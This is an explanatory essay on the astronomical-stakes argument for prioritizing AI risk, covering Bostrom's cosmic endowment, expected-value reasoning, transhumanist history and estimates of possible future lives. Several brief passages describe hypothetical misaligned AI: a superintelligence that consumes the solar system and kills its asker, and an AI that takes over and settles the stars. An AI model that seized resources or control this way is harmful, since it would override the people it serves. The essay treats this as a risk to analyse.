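# The cosmic endowment and the astronomical-stakes argument for prioritizing AI risk

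## What the argument says and the steps it is built from

The astronomical-stakes argument in ethics starts from the premise that the future open to humanity may be enormously larger than its past, with more people, over more time, on more worlds. Its conclusion is that even a small reduction in the chance of losing that future outweighs most other good that anyone could do. Writers on the subject use the term "cosmic endowment" for all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in 2003, and its supporters have since applied it mainly to the risks from artificial intelligence.

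*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives an example in which humanity never leaves Earth and ten billion people live in each century for 10,000 centuries, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. That makes 10¹⁴ lives, or a hundred trillion. If a project lowers the chance of near-term extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one in a hundred million, it is worth a million lives. The 10¹⁴ figure is the lowest of the three totals in the paper. On the paper's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, the same reduction in risk is worth ten quadrillion lives (10¹⁶).

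In general terms, let V be the value of the future that survival would bring, let p be the chance of survival as things stand, and let d be the amount by which an action raises that chance. If extinction leaves nothing of value, the future is worth p × V on average without the action and (p + d) × V with it. The action is therefore worth the difference:

d × V

The gain does not depend on the starting chance p. Raising the chance from 80 to 81 percent adds a hundredth of V, and so does raising it from 20 to 21. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, expresses the gain from 80 to 81 as a proportion. Since 81/80 is 1.0125, the action raises the expected value of the future by 1.25 percent. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, states the same relation as a loss, with an existential risk of x percent reducing the expected value of the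 future by x percent.

Some catastrophes would leave something of value behind. If what remains has value R, the action is worth d × (V − R). Ord sets R at zero for simplicity, and points out that even if a tenth of V survived, the true gain would be only a tenth smaller.

So a huge V makes a tiny d valuable, and the formula sets no lower limit on how tiny. (The charge of fanaticism, meaning a readiness to give up any certain modest good for a minute chance of a large enough one, starts from here.)

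### The basic concepts

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A worldwide tyranny that could never end would qualify. Bostrom excludes a ten-year Nazi-style empire because humanity could recover from it. Whether something is a risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk for those who had to decide whether to run it.

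Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A rescue attempt that has a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred miners, and otherwise saves no one, has an expected value of ten lives.

Two theories about what makes outcomes good come up throughout the debate. According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting everyone who ever lives. A total utilitarian thinks a thousand centuries are a thousand times as good as one if each has the same number of equally happy people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is judged only by how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create happy people is no loss. On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child deprive nobody, however happy the child would have been.

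For a total utilitarian, the loss from extinction includes every life that would have followed. For a person-affecting utilitarian, if nobody now alive would live to see space settled, the main loss is the time cut from present lives, which Bostrom (2003) put at about 40 years each in *Astronomical Waste*.

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our most important decisions is their effect on the far future, which for Greaves and MacAskill begins roughly a hundred years from now. A donor who held it would choose between malaria nets and asteroid tracking mainly by what each was likely to do for people born after that. The view does not by itself pick out existential risk as the thing to work on. Beckstead suggests that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might also improve the whole future by some fraction. That would be a trajectory change: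 a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. (Beckstead uses the term more widely, so that it takes in averted catastrophes too.)

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, such as a simulated copy of a particular person's brain. Digital minds matter to the argument because they could greatly increase V. Greaves and MacAskill expect that such minds could live in many more environments than biological humans and would turn energy into conscious life more efficiently.

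A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers or humanity would want. In Bostrom's 2002 example, the makers of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

### The steps

The formula alone doesn't give anyone a reason to do anything in particular. Published versions of the argument add the missing steps in different ways. Beckstead's has four premises. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) describes a "standard argument" in five stages, starting with how high the risks from technology are. A version that concludes we should prioritize work on AI risk needs all of the following steps.

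1. The future could be vast. Humanity, or whatever descends from it, might last for millions, billions or trillions of years and might settle other star systems. Nobody has to predict that this will happen. It is enough that the chance is not negligible.

2. It would be good. If the typical future life were miserable, V would be a large negative number and saving the future would do harm. Greaves and MacAskill assume that people will on average have lives of significantly positive welfare.

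3. Lives that would otherwise never exist count. Most of V consists of people who will never be born if humanity dies out. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, an article of 2013, lists this among the assumptions: the value of a life does not depend on whether it already exists or has yet to begin. Anyone with a person-affecting view gets off here, at least where extinction is concerned. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, notes that the stakes can be astronomical without this step, because vast numbers of people will probably live in the future whatever we do, and we might be able to affect how well they live.

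4. Value adds up. Two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life that begins in 2960 counts for as much as one that began in 1960. Beckstead has a version for whole stretches of history, called Period Independence. Divide history into long periods, score each by how well things go in it, and add up the scores. A good century then contributes the same amount however many good centuries came before it.

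5. Probabilities multiply it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand people is worth as much as saving one person for certain, and the same rule goes on applying as the chance shrinks and the prize grows. Probability also enters the estimate of V. Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 percent chance of settling many stars and lasting about 100 trillion. Together that is one chance in 10,000, which still contributes ten billion years to the expected length of the future.

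6. We can change the odds. The d in the formula has to be more than zero, and the effect must not fade as the centuries pass. Ord gives three reasons why existential catastrophes fit: they could happen in our own time, they rule out any later recovery, and people acting together could prevent them. The change may be small. For Beckstead, making the future one millionth better in expectation is already enough.

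7. AI is where we can change the odds most. This is a comparison, so it needs figures for other risks as well.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate what $100 would achieve in each of three fields, measured in future lives or the equivalent in value, for three expected sizes of the future.

| $100 spent on | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
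| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

They credit $100 of malaria nets with saving 0.025 lives in the near future, at about $4,000 per life. In the right-hand column, where humanity stays on Earth and no digital minds exist, they credit $100 spent on asteroids or pandemics with fewer lives than the nets, and $100 spent on AI with 4,000 times as many as the nets.

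The figure in the AI row comes from multiplying two estimates. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1 percent or more, which they regard as highly conservative because expert opinion tended to fall between 1 and 10 percent. They then suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. That lowers the risk by one in 100,000, so $100 gives a d of one in a trillion. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates. The figure also applies to 2021, when, by their account, the one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus was spending under $30 million a year on it. The effect of another $100 depends on how much others have already spent.

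An AI catastrophe also differs from an asteroid strike because an AI that took over might go on to settle the stars in pursuit of its own goals, with a huge workforce of other AIs. Greaves and MacAskill think there are reasons to give such beings moral weight. The loss would then be how much worse this future was than the one humanity might have had. In the formula, R is no longer zero, and the size of the loss depends on how well those beings' lives go.

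### Delay and extinction

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so civilization permanently loses a small part of the endowment each year before it spreads into space. In the strict sense, "astronomical waste" means this loss from delay. The astronomical-stakes argument is about the loss from extinction, which would forfeit everything that is left.

People often confuse the two. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), collects examples of writers who say "astronomical waste" when they mean the cost of dying out, and suggests "astronomical stakes" as the name for that cost. But this term has been misapplied too. *Nick Bostrom* (EA Global, 2015) announced a talk titled "Astronomical stakes" and described it as being about the opportunity costs of delayed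 technological development.

The EA Forum entry argues that because the universe has existed for about ten billion years, its usable resources are unlikely to decay by much more than one part in ten billion a year. A decade's delay then loses about a billionth of everything attainable. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade carries an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

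Ord's framework shows where the gap comes from. Suppose that all of history from now on happens t years earlier, while the date on which humanity ends stays fixed by something outside its control, such as the death of the sun. Humanity then skips t years at today's level of value and gains t years at the final level:

(value per year at the end − value per year now) × t

This expression does not include the length of the future, whereas the gain from better odds of survival is a fraction of the whole future and so grows in proportion to its length. Ord finds that if humanity has a million years ahead of it, most of them spent on a high plateau, bringing everything forward by a year is worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. If faster progress also brings humanity's end forward, as it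 might when a dangerous technology causes that end, the extra years at the end are lost. On Ord's simplest model, faster progress then does slight harm, because humanity has only skipped some years at today's level.

The two losses can also favor opposite policies. Someone who counted only the waste from delay would want new technology as soon as possible. But according to the EA Forum entry, most existential risk also comes from new technology, so someone who also counts the future forfeited in a catastrophe must first consider how faster development changes the odds of one. Bostrom's 2003 paper recommends safety over speed, even though its subtitle refers to delay.

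## The transhumanist vision of a settled universe, 1979 to 2002

The vision of the future behind Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* developed over about two decades, mostly in the work of physicists, engineers and transhumanists. Transhumanists believe that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and many hope that humanity will give rise to posthumans, beings whose capacities far exceed any present human's.

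Transhumanist hopes of settling space predate 1979. *Cosmos-politanism*, by Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, begins its history of transhumanist visions of global order with the First World War, and in 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal described artificial worlds in space and human brains living on in machine bodies. From 1979 onward, writers tried to use physics and engineering to estimate how large and long-lived such a future could be.

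### Physics, probes and machine minds

The physicist Freeman Dyson asked in *Time Without End* (1979) whether life could go on forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. The stars would burn out, so living things would have to manage on a finite store of energy. Dyson supposed that a mind depends on its structure and not on its material, so that it could move into colder and colder bodies. He also assumed that a creature at half the temperature lives half as fast and uses energy a quarter as fast. Each thought then costs half as much. With T for temperature:

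thoughts per year ∝ T

energy per year ∝ T²

If a creature's temperature falls over time t as t^(−3/4), its total number of thoughts grows as t^(1/4), without limit, while the total energy it uses approaches a fixed amount. But a very cold creature produces heat faster than it can shed it. Dyson therefore proposed that the creature hibernate, thinking in bursts and sleeping for longer and longer stretches while it cools.

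Dyson gave the later argument its timescale and also brought purpose into cosmology. In *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković (2002) quotes a passage where Dyson says that nobody can calculate the long-range future of the universe without including life and intelligence, and so without considering what intelligent beings might want. But a civilization in Dyson's universe has no need to hurry, because its future is infinite.

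John Barrow and Frank Tipler described a way to settle the galaxy in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). A von Neumann probe flies to another star, mines the local rock, builds copies of itself and sends them on. One launch could be enough, because each generation has more probes than the last. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that a wave of probes moving only as fast as the Voyager spacecraft could reach every star in the galaxy within two billion years. The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old, and Barrow and Tipler took the absence of alien probes as evidence that humans are alone in it. If so, the galaxy was open to human settlement. Ćirković cautions that even the keenest supporters of the probe idea don't claim that every intelligent species would expand this way.

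In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves, and warned that such replicators might destroy the living world. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), imagined a surgeon scanning a brain layer by layer and transferring the mind to a computer. Moravec's book led people to picture digital minds in space. The number of such lives a star could support would depend on how much computing its energy could power.

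### The Extropians and star-sized computers

In the 1990s the Extropians, a transhumanist group around the philosopher Max More, brought these ideas together on their mailing list. The first of More's Extropian principles was "boundless expansion", which covered longer lives, greater intelligence and the spread of humanity into space. It was an ideal of growth and personal freedom, and was not based on any obligation to people who might never be born.

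The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He called this event the Singularity and asked whether anyone could guide it so that humans would survive.

Other writers worked on how much thought matter and energy could support. In 1999 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, published a study of "Jupiter brains", computers the size of planets. He treated them as an engineering problem, with limits set by heat, memory density and the time signals take to cross the machine. Robert Bradbury described a computer the size of a solar system, the "Matrioshka brain", made of computing shells nested around a star, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*,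 a July 1999 post to the list, he conceded that a Jupiter brain might solve a limited set of problems faster because its signals have less far to travel, but he thought the larger design was better for the largest problems.

Bradbury thought a civilization would need a whole star before long. In an exchange that Lorrey (1999) quotes on the list, he cites an older argument of Dyson's that with growth of only 1 percent a year, humanity's power use would equal the sun's entire output in 3,000 years.

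In *Remembering Robert Bradbury*, Dvorsky (2011) lists Sandberg and Bostrom among those influenced by such ideas. An admirer's obituary is weak evidence by itself, but Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* also shows the influence, because it takes its figure for the computing power of a star from Bradbury's manuscript on Matrioshka brains.

### The duty to hurry

None of this yet told anyone what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, drew a practical conclusion in "Staring into the Singularity", an essay that he announced to the Extropians in November 1996. According to the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), the essay included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. (The essay changed later. A commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a page on the forum LessWrong, could find no copy older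 than one updated in 2000.)

Yudkowsky explained the reasoning two weeks later in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996). People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. A goal that justified itself would be the meaning of life, but nobody knows what it is. Minds far beyond ours, which Yudkowsky called Powers, might be able to find out, so the sensible thing in the meantime is to create them. This reasoning makes creating them overridingly urgent on moral grounds, without counting future people. Yudkowsky was also confident that the Powers would be ethical and would not kill us, because they would know if human lives had objective meaning.

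Yudkowsky gave up the second half of that assurance in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), which also says that large parts of the 1996 essay were wrong. He thought the Powers would still be ethical but might take humans apart for efficiency. He said his commitment would be much the same whether the probabilities were 0 or 90 percent. Humanity was certain to die out eventually, he reasoned, and it would not be so terrible to die giving rise to something greater.

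*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) defined failure as an event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system and so permanently prevents the Singularity. A war that killed billions would "probably count as at least a partial failure." Yudkowsky considered nanotechnology the most likely cause of total failure and proposed building a self-improving AI first, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. This approach ranked catastrophes by the future they would cut off, and Yudkowsky used it to argue for building AI faster. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* gave the duty a name, describing a Singularitarian as the Singularity's "advocate, defender, and agent".

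### Catastrophe as lost potential

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined existential risk and turned the fear of losing the future into a subject for research. He had presented an earlier version in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, and the published paper has much in common with the plan for the Singularity. It puts the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the causes of sudden extinction. It also recommends developing superintelligence early, because superintelligence could help reduce other dangers, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

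The difference lies in how much counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom sorts existential disasters into four groups:

- Bangs are sudden extinctions.
- In a crunch, humans live on but permanently lose the chance to become posthuman.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but realizes only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- Whimpers are posthuman civilizations that slowly and irrevocably lose nearly everything we value.

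Only the first group requires everyone to die. A crunch could come from a world government that permanently stops technological progress, or from the technology proving too difficult. Bostrom accepts that humanity cannot avoid existential disaster without advanced technology, since never developing it would itself be one. The transhumanist ideal is therefore part of the definition. A peaceful human civilization that stayed on Earth until the planet became uninhabitable counts as a disaster in Bostrom's classification, but someone content with that outcome would have no reason to call it one.

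The paper also reflects the older transhumanist hope of living to see the posthuman world. Bostrom notes that if "desirable" means desirable for the people now alive, then even a smooth transition eighty years away would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would be dead by then. He leaves open whether "desirable" should be defined that way. He calls it misguided to set the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, and adds that even 1 percent would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake. The paper ends with a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

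### The symposium of June 2002

The same publication, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, held an online symposium a few months later. The journal had formerly been the *Journal of Transhumanism*, as Ćirković notes in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a longer version of his contribution to the symposium. The editor, Mark Walker, announced the first two papers, Ćirković's and the first version of *Astronomical Waste*, on June 1 in *Practical Cosmology Symposium* (Walker, 2002). When five papers were online, Walker invited comments on the Extropians list, with More's permission. Most of the other contributors wrote about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if the universe has had so much time to produce them.

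Ćirković found in cosmology the deadline that Dyson's universe had lacked. His measure of a civilization's success is its total number of observer-moments, meaning short stretches of one observer's experience:

total = ∫ N(t) σ(t) dt

N(t) is the number of observers alive at time t, and σ(t) is the average rate at which each of them has such moments. Ćirković thinks it plausible that advanced civilizations will try to maximize this total. He then imagines a civilization whose astronomers at first believe they live in a universe like Dyson's, where the total can be infinite, and nobody feels any urgency. New observations then show that the universe's expansion is accelerating, as supernova observations had recently shown for ours. Most galaxies will eventually pass beyond a horizon that no signal can cross. Space also has a minimum temperature, extremely low but above absolute zero, so Dyson's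 creatures can't go on cooling forever. The total is now finite, and its size depends on how soon settlement begins.

The part about cooling was still in dispute. In May, Bradbury (2002) replied on the list to a post reporting that a new paper by the physicists Katherine Freese and William Kinney had found Dyson's arguments still valid. The case for starting early doesn't depend on that dispute, because the horizon puts galaxies out of reach either way.

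Bostrom's paper starts from Ćirković's estimate of the lives lost to a century's delay. But the two draw opposite lessons from existential risk. Ćirković observes that a civilization confined to a small region is more exposed to it, which makes the loss from delay even greater than his figure suggests, while Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed.

The discussion on the list was mostly about aliens and engineering. Hal Finney (2002), a programmer who had only skimmed some of the papers, pointed out that Bostrom's calculation covers the local supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes nobody else lives there. Finney thought the Fermi paradox was a much bigger problem than people usually suggested. The Virgo Cluster has 2,500 galaxies within 60 million light-years, and a civilization expanding from any of them would very probably have reached us by now. Beyond it are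 billions more visible galaxies, none of which looks engineered. Either humans would be the first to expand anywhere in the visible universe, or some regions have already gone dark because their inhabitants capture all the starlight. Damien Broderick (2002), a science fiction writer, liked this last idea and had suggested something similar in a book.

Bostrom replied the next day. He agreed that a civilization able to fill one galaxy would very likely go on to fill the rest of the accessible universe. But the supercluster was enough to make his point, and limiting the argument to it meant he did not have to show that more distant regions were also empty. This is a fair answer to the charge of assuming too much, and Finney's own reasoning about the Virgo Cluster supports it, but it doesn't explain why the supercluster should be empty. *Existential Risks* had discussed that question using the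 idea of a "Great Filter", at least one extremely improbable step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads visibly through space. Bostrom thought the biological evidence allowed for this step to be behind us, in which case the lack of visible civilizations is no threat to our future. If the step is still ahead, few civilizations like ours ever get to use their endowment, and the expected size of the future is smaller.

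A list member writing as spike66 (2002) doubted that anyone could travel between galaxies. In a second message, spike66 proposed a plutonium-powered ship that would carry 20 to 30 people at a time for a few hundred years, and thought that the fuel needed for braking would limit it to about 1 percent of the speed of light. If nothing could go much faster, other galaxies would be out of reach. Eugen Leitl (2002) answered that a beam from home could push a probe to nearly the speed of light, so the probe would only need to carry an engine for slowing down, and that a cloud of self-repairing probes could survive the trip. Even if spike66 was right, Bostrom's argument would be only slightly weaker, with the Milky Way's few hundred billion stars at most in place of the ten trillion he counted in the supercluster. Spike66 still thought humans should get going, because if they were the first in the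 galaxy, all of it was theirs.

Finney and Leitl had a more important disagreement about why advanced civilizations would expand. Finney thought they would do so because they believed that bringing life to a dead universe makes it better, a belief he shared. Leitl replied that their reasons didn't matter, since bacteria spread without believing anything, and whatever stops reproducing becomes irrelevant on a cosmic scale. Neither meant this as a criticism of *Astronomical Waste*, but Leitl's position threatens the assumption that the future would be good. If selection alone determines who settles the stars, the settlers will be whatever copies itself fastest. Bostrom had described that danger in *Existential Risks*. Digital minds that spend resources on things they merely enjoy could lose out to minds that spend everything on growth, and the winners might not even be conscious. He thought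 the only way to prevent this might be a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

Nobody in these exchanges challenged the ethics of Bostrom's paper. This is only weak evidence that the ethics were sound, because people who had joined a list devoted to boundless expansion were unlikely to ask whether an empty universe was a loss.

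### Sagan, Parfit and Leslie

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the moral claim independently of the Extropians in a 1983 *Foreign Affairs* article about nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from a nuclear war might cause. He assumed that the world's population would stay constant, that people would live about 100 years and that humanity would last ten million years, a typical span for a successful species. Without assuming space travel or digital minds, he estimated that 500 trillion people were yet to come. By this measure, he wrote, extinction would be a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions.

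A year later the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. Utilitarians would agree because of the lost happiness, and others would agree because of what humanity might still have achieved in science, art and morality. His comparison can therefore persuade people who reject total utilitarianism.

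Bostrom's debt to the philosopher John Leslie is the easiest to document. Bostrom cites Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) on plutonium stocks, mass extinctions and the ethics of human extinction, and thanks Leslie for comments. Like Bostrom after him, Leslie surveyed the threats to humanity, but he also defended the doomsday argument, which counts against a vast future. The argument is that if trillions of people are still to come, we are improbably early among all humans, whereas our position would be unremarkable if humanity ended soon. Bostrom took the argument seriously but held that the conditions for applying it to us are not met.

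The astronomical-stakes argument depends less on transhumanism's vast future populations than one might expect. Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people is five times the lowest total that Greaves and MacAskill considered. Multiplying their estimates for that case by five makes $100 spent on AI safety worth 500 lives and $100 spent on pandemic preparedness worth a tenth of a life, both more than the same amount spent on malaria nets. The argument requires galaxies full of digital minds only when spending has a much smaller effect on risk, as it does for asteroids.

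But those estimates already treat AI as a likely cause of catastrophe, and that idea did come to Bostrom's argument largely through transhumanists. Sagan and Parfit were writing about nuclear weapons, while Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were thinking about machines more intelligent than people, at first often with more hope than fear. Transhumanism also raised the standard for what counts as saving the future. Sagan hoped nuclear war would not prevent 500 trillion people from living ordinary human lives on Earth over ten million years. Bostrom's 2002 paper would class that future as a "crunch", a type of existential catastrophe, if those people never had the chance to become anything more.

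## How the number of possible future lives is estimated

The lowest estimate that Greaves and MacAskill considered was 10¹⁴ future lives. Other published estimates go up to 10⁵⁸, which is 10⁴⁴ times as many. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about whether people will ever leave Earth and whether they will still have biological bodies if they do. Disagreements about astronomy account for very little of it.

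### Lives lost in a century of delay

The best-known calculation is in *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom wanted a lower bound on the lives lost in each century that the Virgo Supercluster stays unsettled. He put the number of its stars at 10¹³. He used Bradbury's figure of 10⁴² operations per second for the computing power that one star could supply, and 10¹⁷ operations per second for a human brain:

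10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

About 10³⁸ simulated brains could run at once. If each life lasts a century, a century of delay means the loss of about 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay means the loss of about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom gives as roughly 10²⁹.

The estimate of how much computing it takes to simulate a human brain is little better than a guess. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, puts it at 10¹⁶ operations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second. The entry adds that 100 operations might not be enough to simulate a synapse faithfully. The estimated number of lives is inversely proportional to this figure, so if a brain needs a thousand times more computing, only a thousandth as many can run.

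Bostrom also made an estimate that excludes simulated brains. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives. He called this his most conservative estimate, but ten billion people per average star is a high figure, and his assumptions ten years later implied a million.

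Ćirković had arrived at a much larger loss, about 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives per century, by starting from energy. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that is proportional to the temperature, a rule known as Landauer's principle. Ćirković took the supercluster's stars to be about a trillion times as bright as the sun. At 2.73 kelvin, the present temperature of empty space, a century of that starlight could pay for 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits. He supposed that a civilization would put a tenth of the energy to use, and took from Dyson the estimate that a human being amounts to 10²³ bits:

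5 × 10⁷⁰ × 0.1 ÷ 10²³ = 5 × 10⁴⁶

Bostrom objected that Ćirković's estimate treats all the lost entropy as usable, though no known technology comes close to being able to use it, and that a lower bound should not use such an assumption. Ćirković in fact counted only a tenth of the energy, but he still assumed computers running at the theoretical limit.

The objection is about Ćirković's civilization getting about 150,000 times as much computing out of the supercluster as Bostrom's does. Bostrom didn't mention a further problem, which is that Ćirković's civilization also spends only about 1/3,000 as much computing on each life. If one operation uses one bit, the 10²³ bits Ćirković allows per life would run a brain at Bostrom's rate for about twelve days.

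### Totals for the whole future

These figures are rates of loss, but Bostrom's 2013 article gives totals. Its figure for Earth is in lives, while its figures for space are mainly in life-years. The same population has 100 times as many life-years as lives, so it helps to show the two side by side.

| Who lives where | Life-years | Lives of 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
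| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² |
| Digital minds across the reachable universe | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² |

The top row is a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. For the other two, the article's notes give a reachable radius of 4.74 billion parsecs, or about 15 billion light-years, and a density for ordinary matter. Together these imply about 6 × 10⁵¹ kilograms. If 1 percent of that is in stars, there are roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ stars as heavy as the sun. Bostrom supposes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years:

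3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 1,000 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 3 × 10³⁴ life-years

For digital minds, each star supplies 10⁴² operations per second for 5 billion years, which is 1.6 × 10¹⁷ seconds:

3 × 10¹⁹ × 10⁴² × 1.6 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 5 × 10⁷⁸ operations

A brain running at 10¹⁷ operations per second performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, so the total is a little over 10⁵⁴ life-years, as in the table. The article equates 10⁵⁴ life-years with 10⁷¹ operations. This looks like a slip, because 10⁷¹ is 10⁵⁴ multiplied by 10¹⁷ without converting years into seconds, but it doesn't affect the number of lives.

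Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has higher figures for both kinds of people. It puts the stars within reach at between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰, depending on how fast probes can travel, and supposes that one star in ten has a suitable planet or could be given one. With the larger number of stars:

10²⁰ × 0.1 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10³⁵ biological lives

This estimate is a thousand times the 2013 figure, mostly because it assumes that habitable planets are a hundred times more common. Including people living in rotating space habitats could raise it by many more orders of magnitude.

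For digital minds, *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives at least 10⁸⁵ operations, or 10⁵⁸ lives. A calculation from the physics supports both numbers. The sun gives off nearly 4 × 10²⁶ watts. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so computers close to that limit could get about 10⁴⁷ operations per second from a star like the sun. If 10²⁰ such stars shine for 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 30 billion years, the total is 10⁸⁵. Divided among 10⁵⁸ lives, that is 10²⁷ operations each, enough to run a brain for a century at about 3 × 10¹⁷ per second.

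The estimated number of possible digital lives rose a millionfold between 2013 and 2014. A factor of 100,000 in that increase comes from assuming more efficient computers, not from the discovery of more stars.

### How far a civilization could spread

All the larger totals depend on how much of the universe is within reach. The limit comes from the accelerating expansion of space, which also gave Ćirković his deadline. Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to its size now. Measured in today's distances, a craft that keeps up a speed v can cover at most

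R = ∫ v/a(t) dt

from now into the infinite future. Because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, R is finite. For light, *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion light-years, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives 16.5 billion. Ord calls the sphere with this radius the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can observe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Even the low end is ten times the largest number of stars in *Superintelligence*.

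A spacecraft that maintains a fixed fraction of light speed can reach that fraction of the distance light can, so the volume within its reach is proportional to the cube of its speed. At a tenth of light speed, it can reach a thousandth of the matter. The member of the Extropians list mentioned earlier expected ships to manage only 1 percent of light speed. By Ord's figures, such ships could still leave the Milky Way, since escaping it from here takes about 0.2 percent of light speed, but they could reach only about a millionth of the affectable universe.

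*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes what it would take to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. The swarm would power launchers that send probes to each galaxy without stops at stars along the way. Each is a von Neumann probe, carrying a self-copying machine that weighs only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose that weight partly by comparison with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can grow into an oak.

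A probe also has to stop, so most of its mass is fuel for braking. A 35-tonne probe with a fission engine could be launched at 50 percent of light speed, which puts 116 million galaxies within reach. A 15-tonne fusion probe could be launched at 80 percent, which raises the number to 762 million, and a 5-kilogram antimatter probe at 99 percent, which raises it to 4.13 billion. The fusion launch needs the most energy, and the swarm could supply it in six hours. If the replicator can't be made lighter than a 500-tonne design from 1980, the same launch takes 11,400 years, still a short time on a cosmic scale.

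Halving the launch speed shrinks the reachable volume by more than the cube rule suggests, because these probes coast and the expansion of space slows them. A probe launched at 50 percent of light speed gets only about half as far as one that repeatedly accelerates back to that speed.

All this shows that known physics doesn't rule the project out, but not that anyone could do it. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone one that still works after billions of years in transit. Armstrong and Sandberg think the efficiency they assume for fission rockets may be their least conservative assumption.

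By comparison, delay reduces the number of reachable galaxies only slightly. Ord finds that the affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in 5 billion of its volume. This rate is about twice the upper estimate in the EA Forum entry on astronomical waste. A delay of a million years loses 0.02 percent of the galaxies, and a delay of a billion loses about 20 percent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of our Local Group remain reachable, since gravity holds them together. These limits assume that expansion keeps accelerating, as in the standard cosmological model. Ord points out some evidence against that model, and his analysis would have to be redone if the acceleration stopped.

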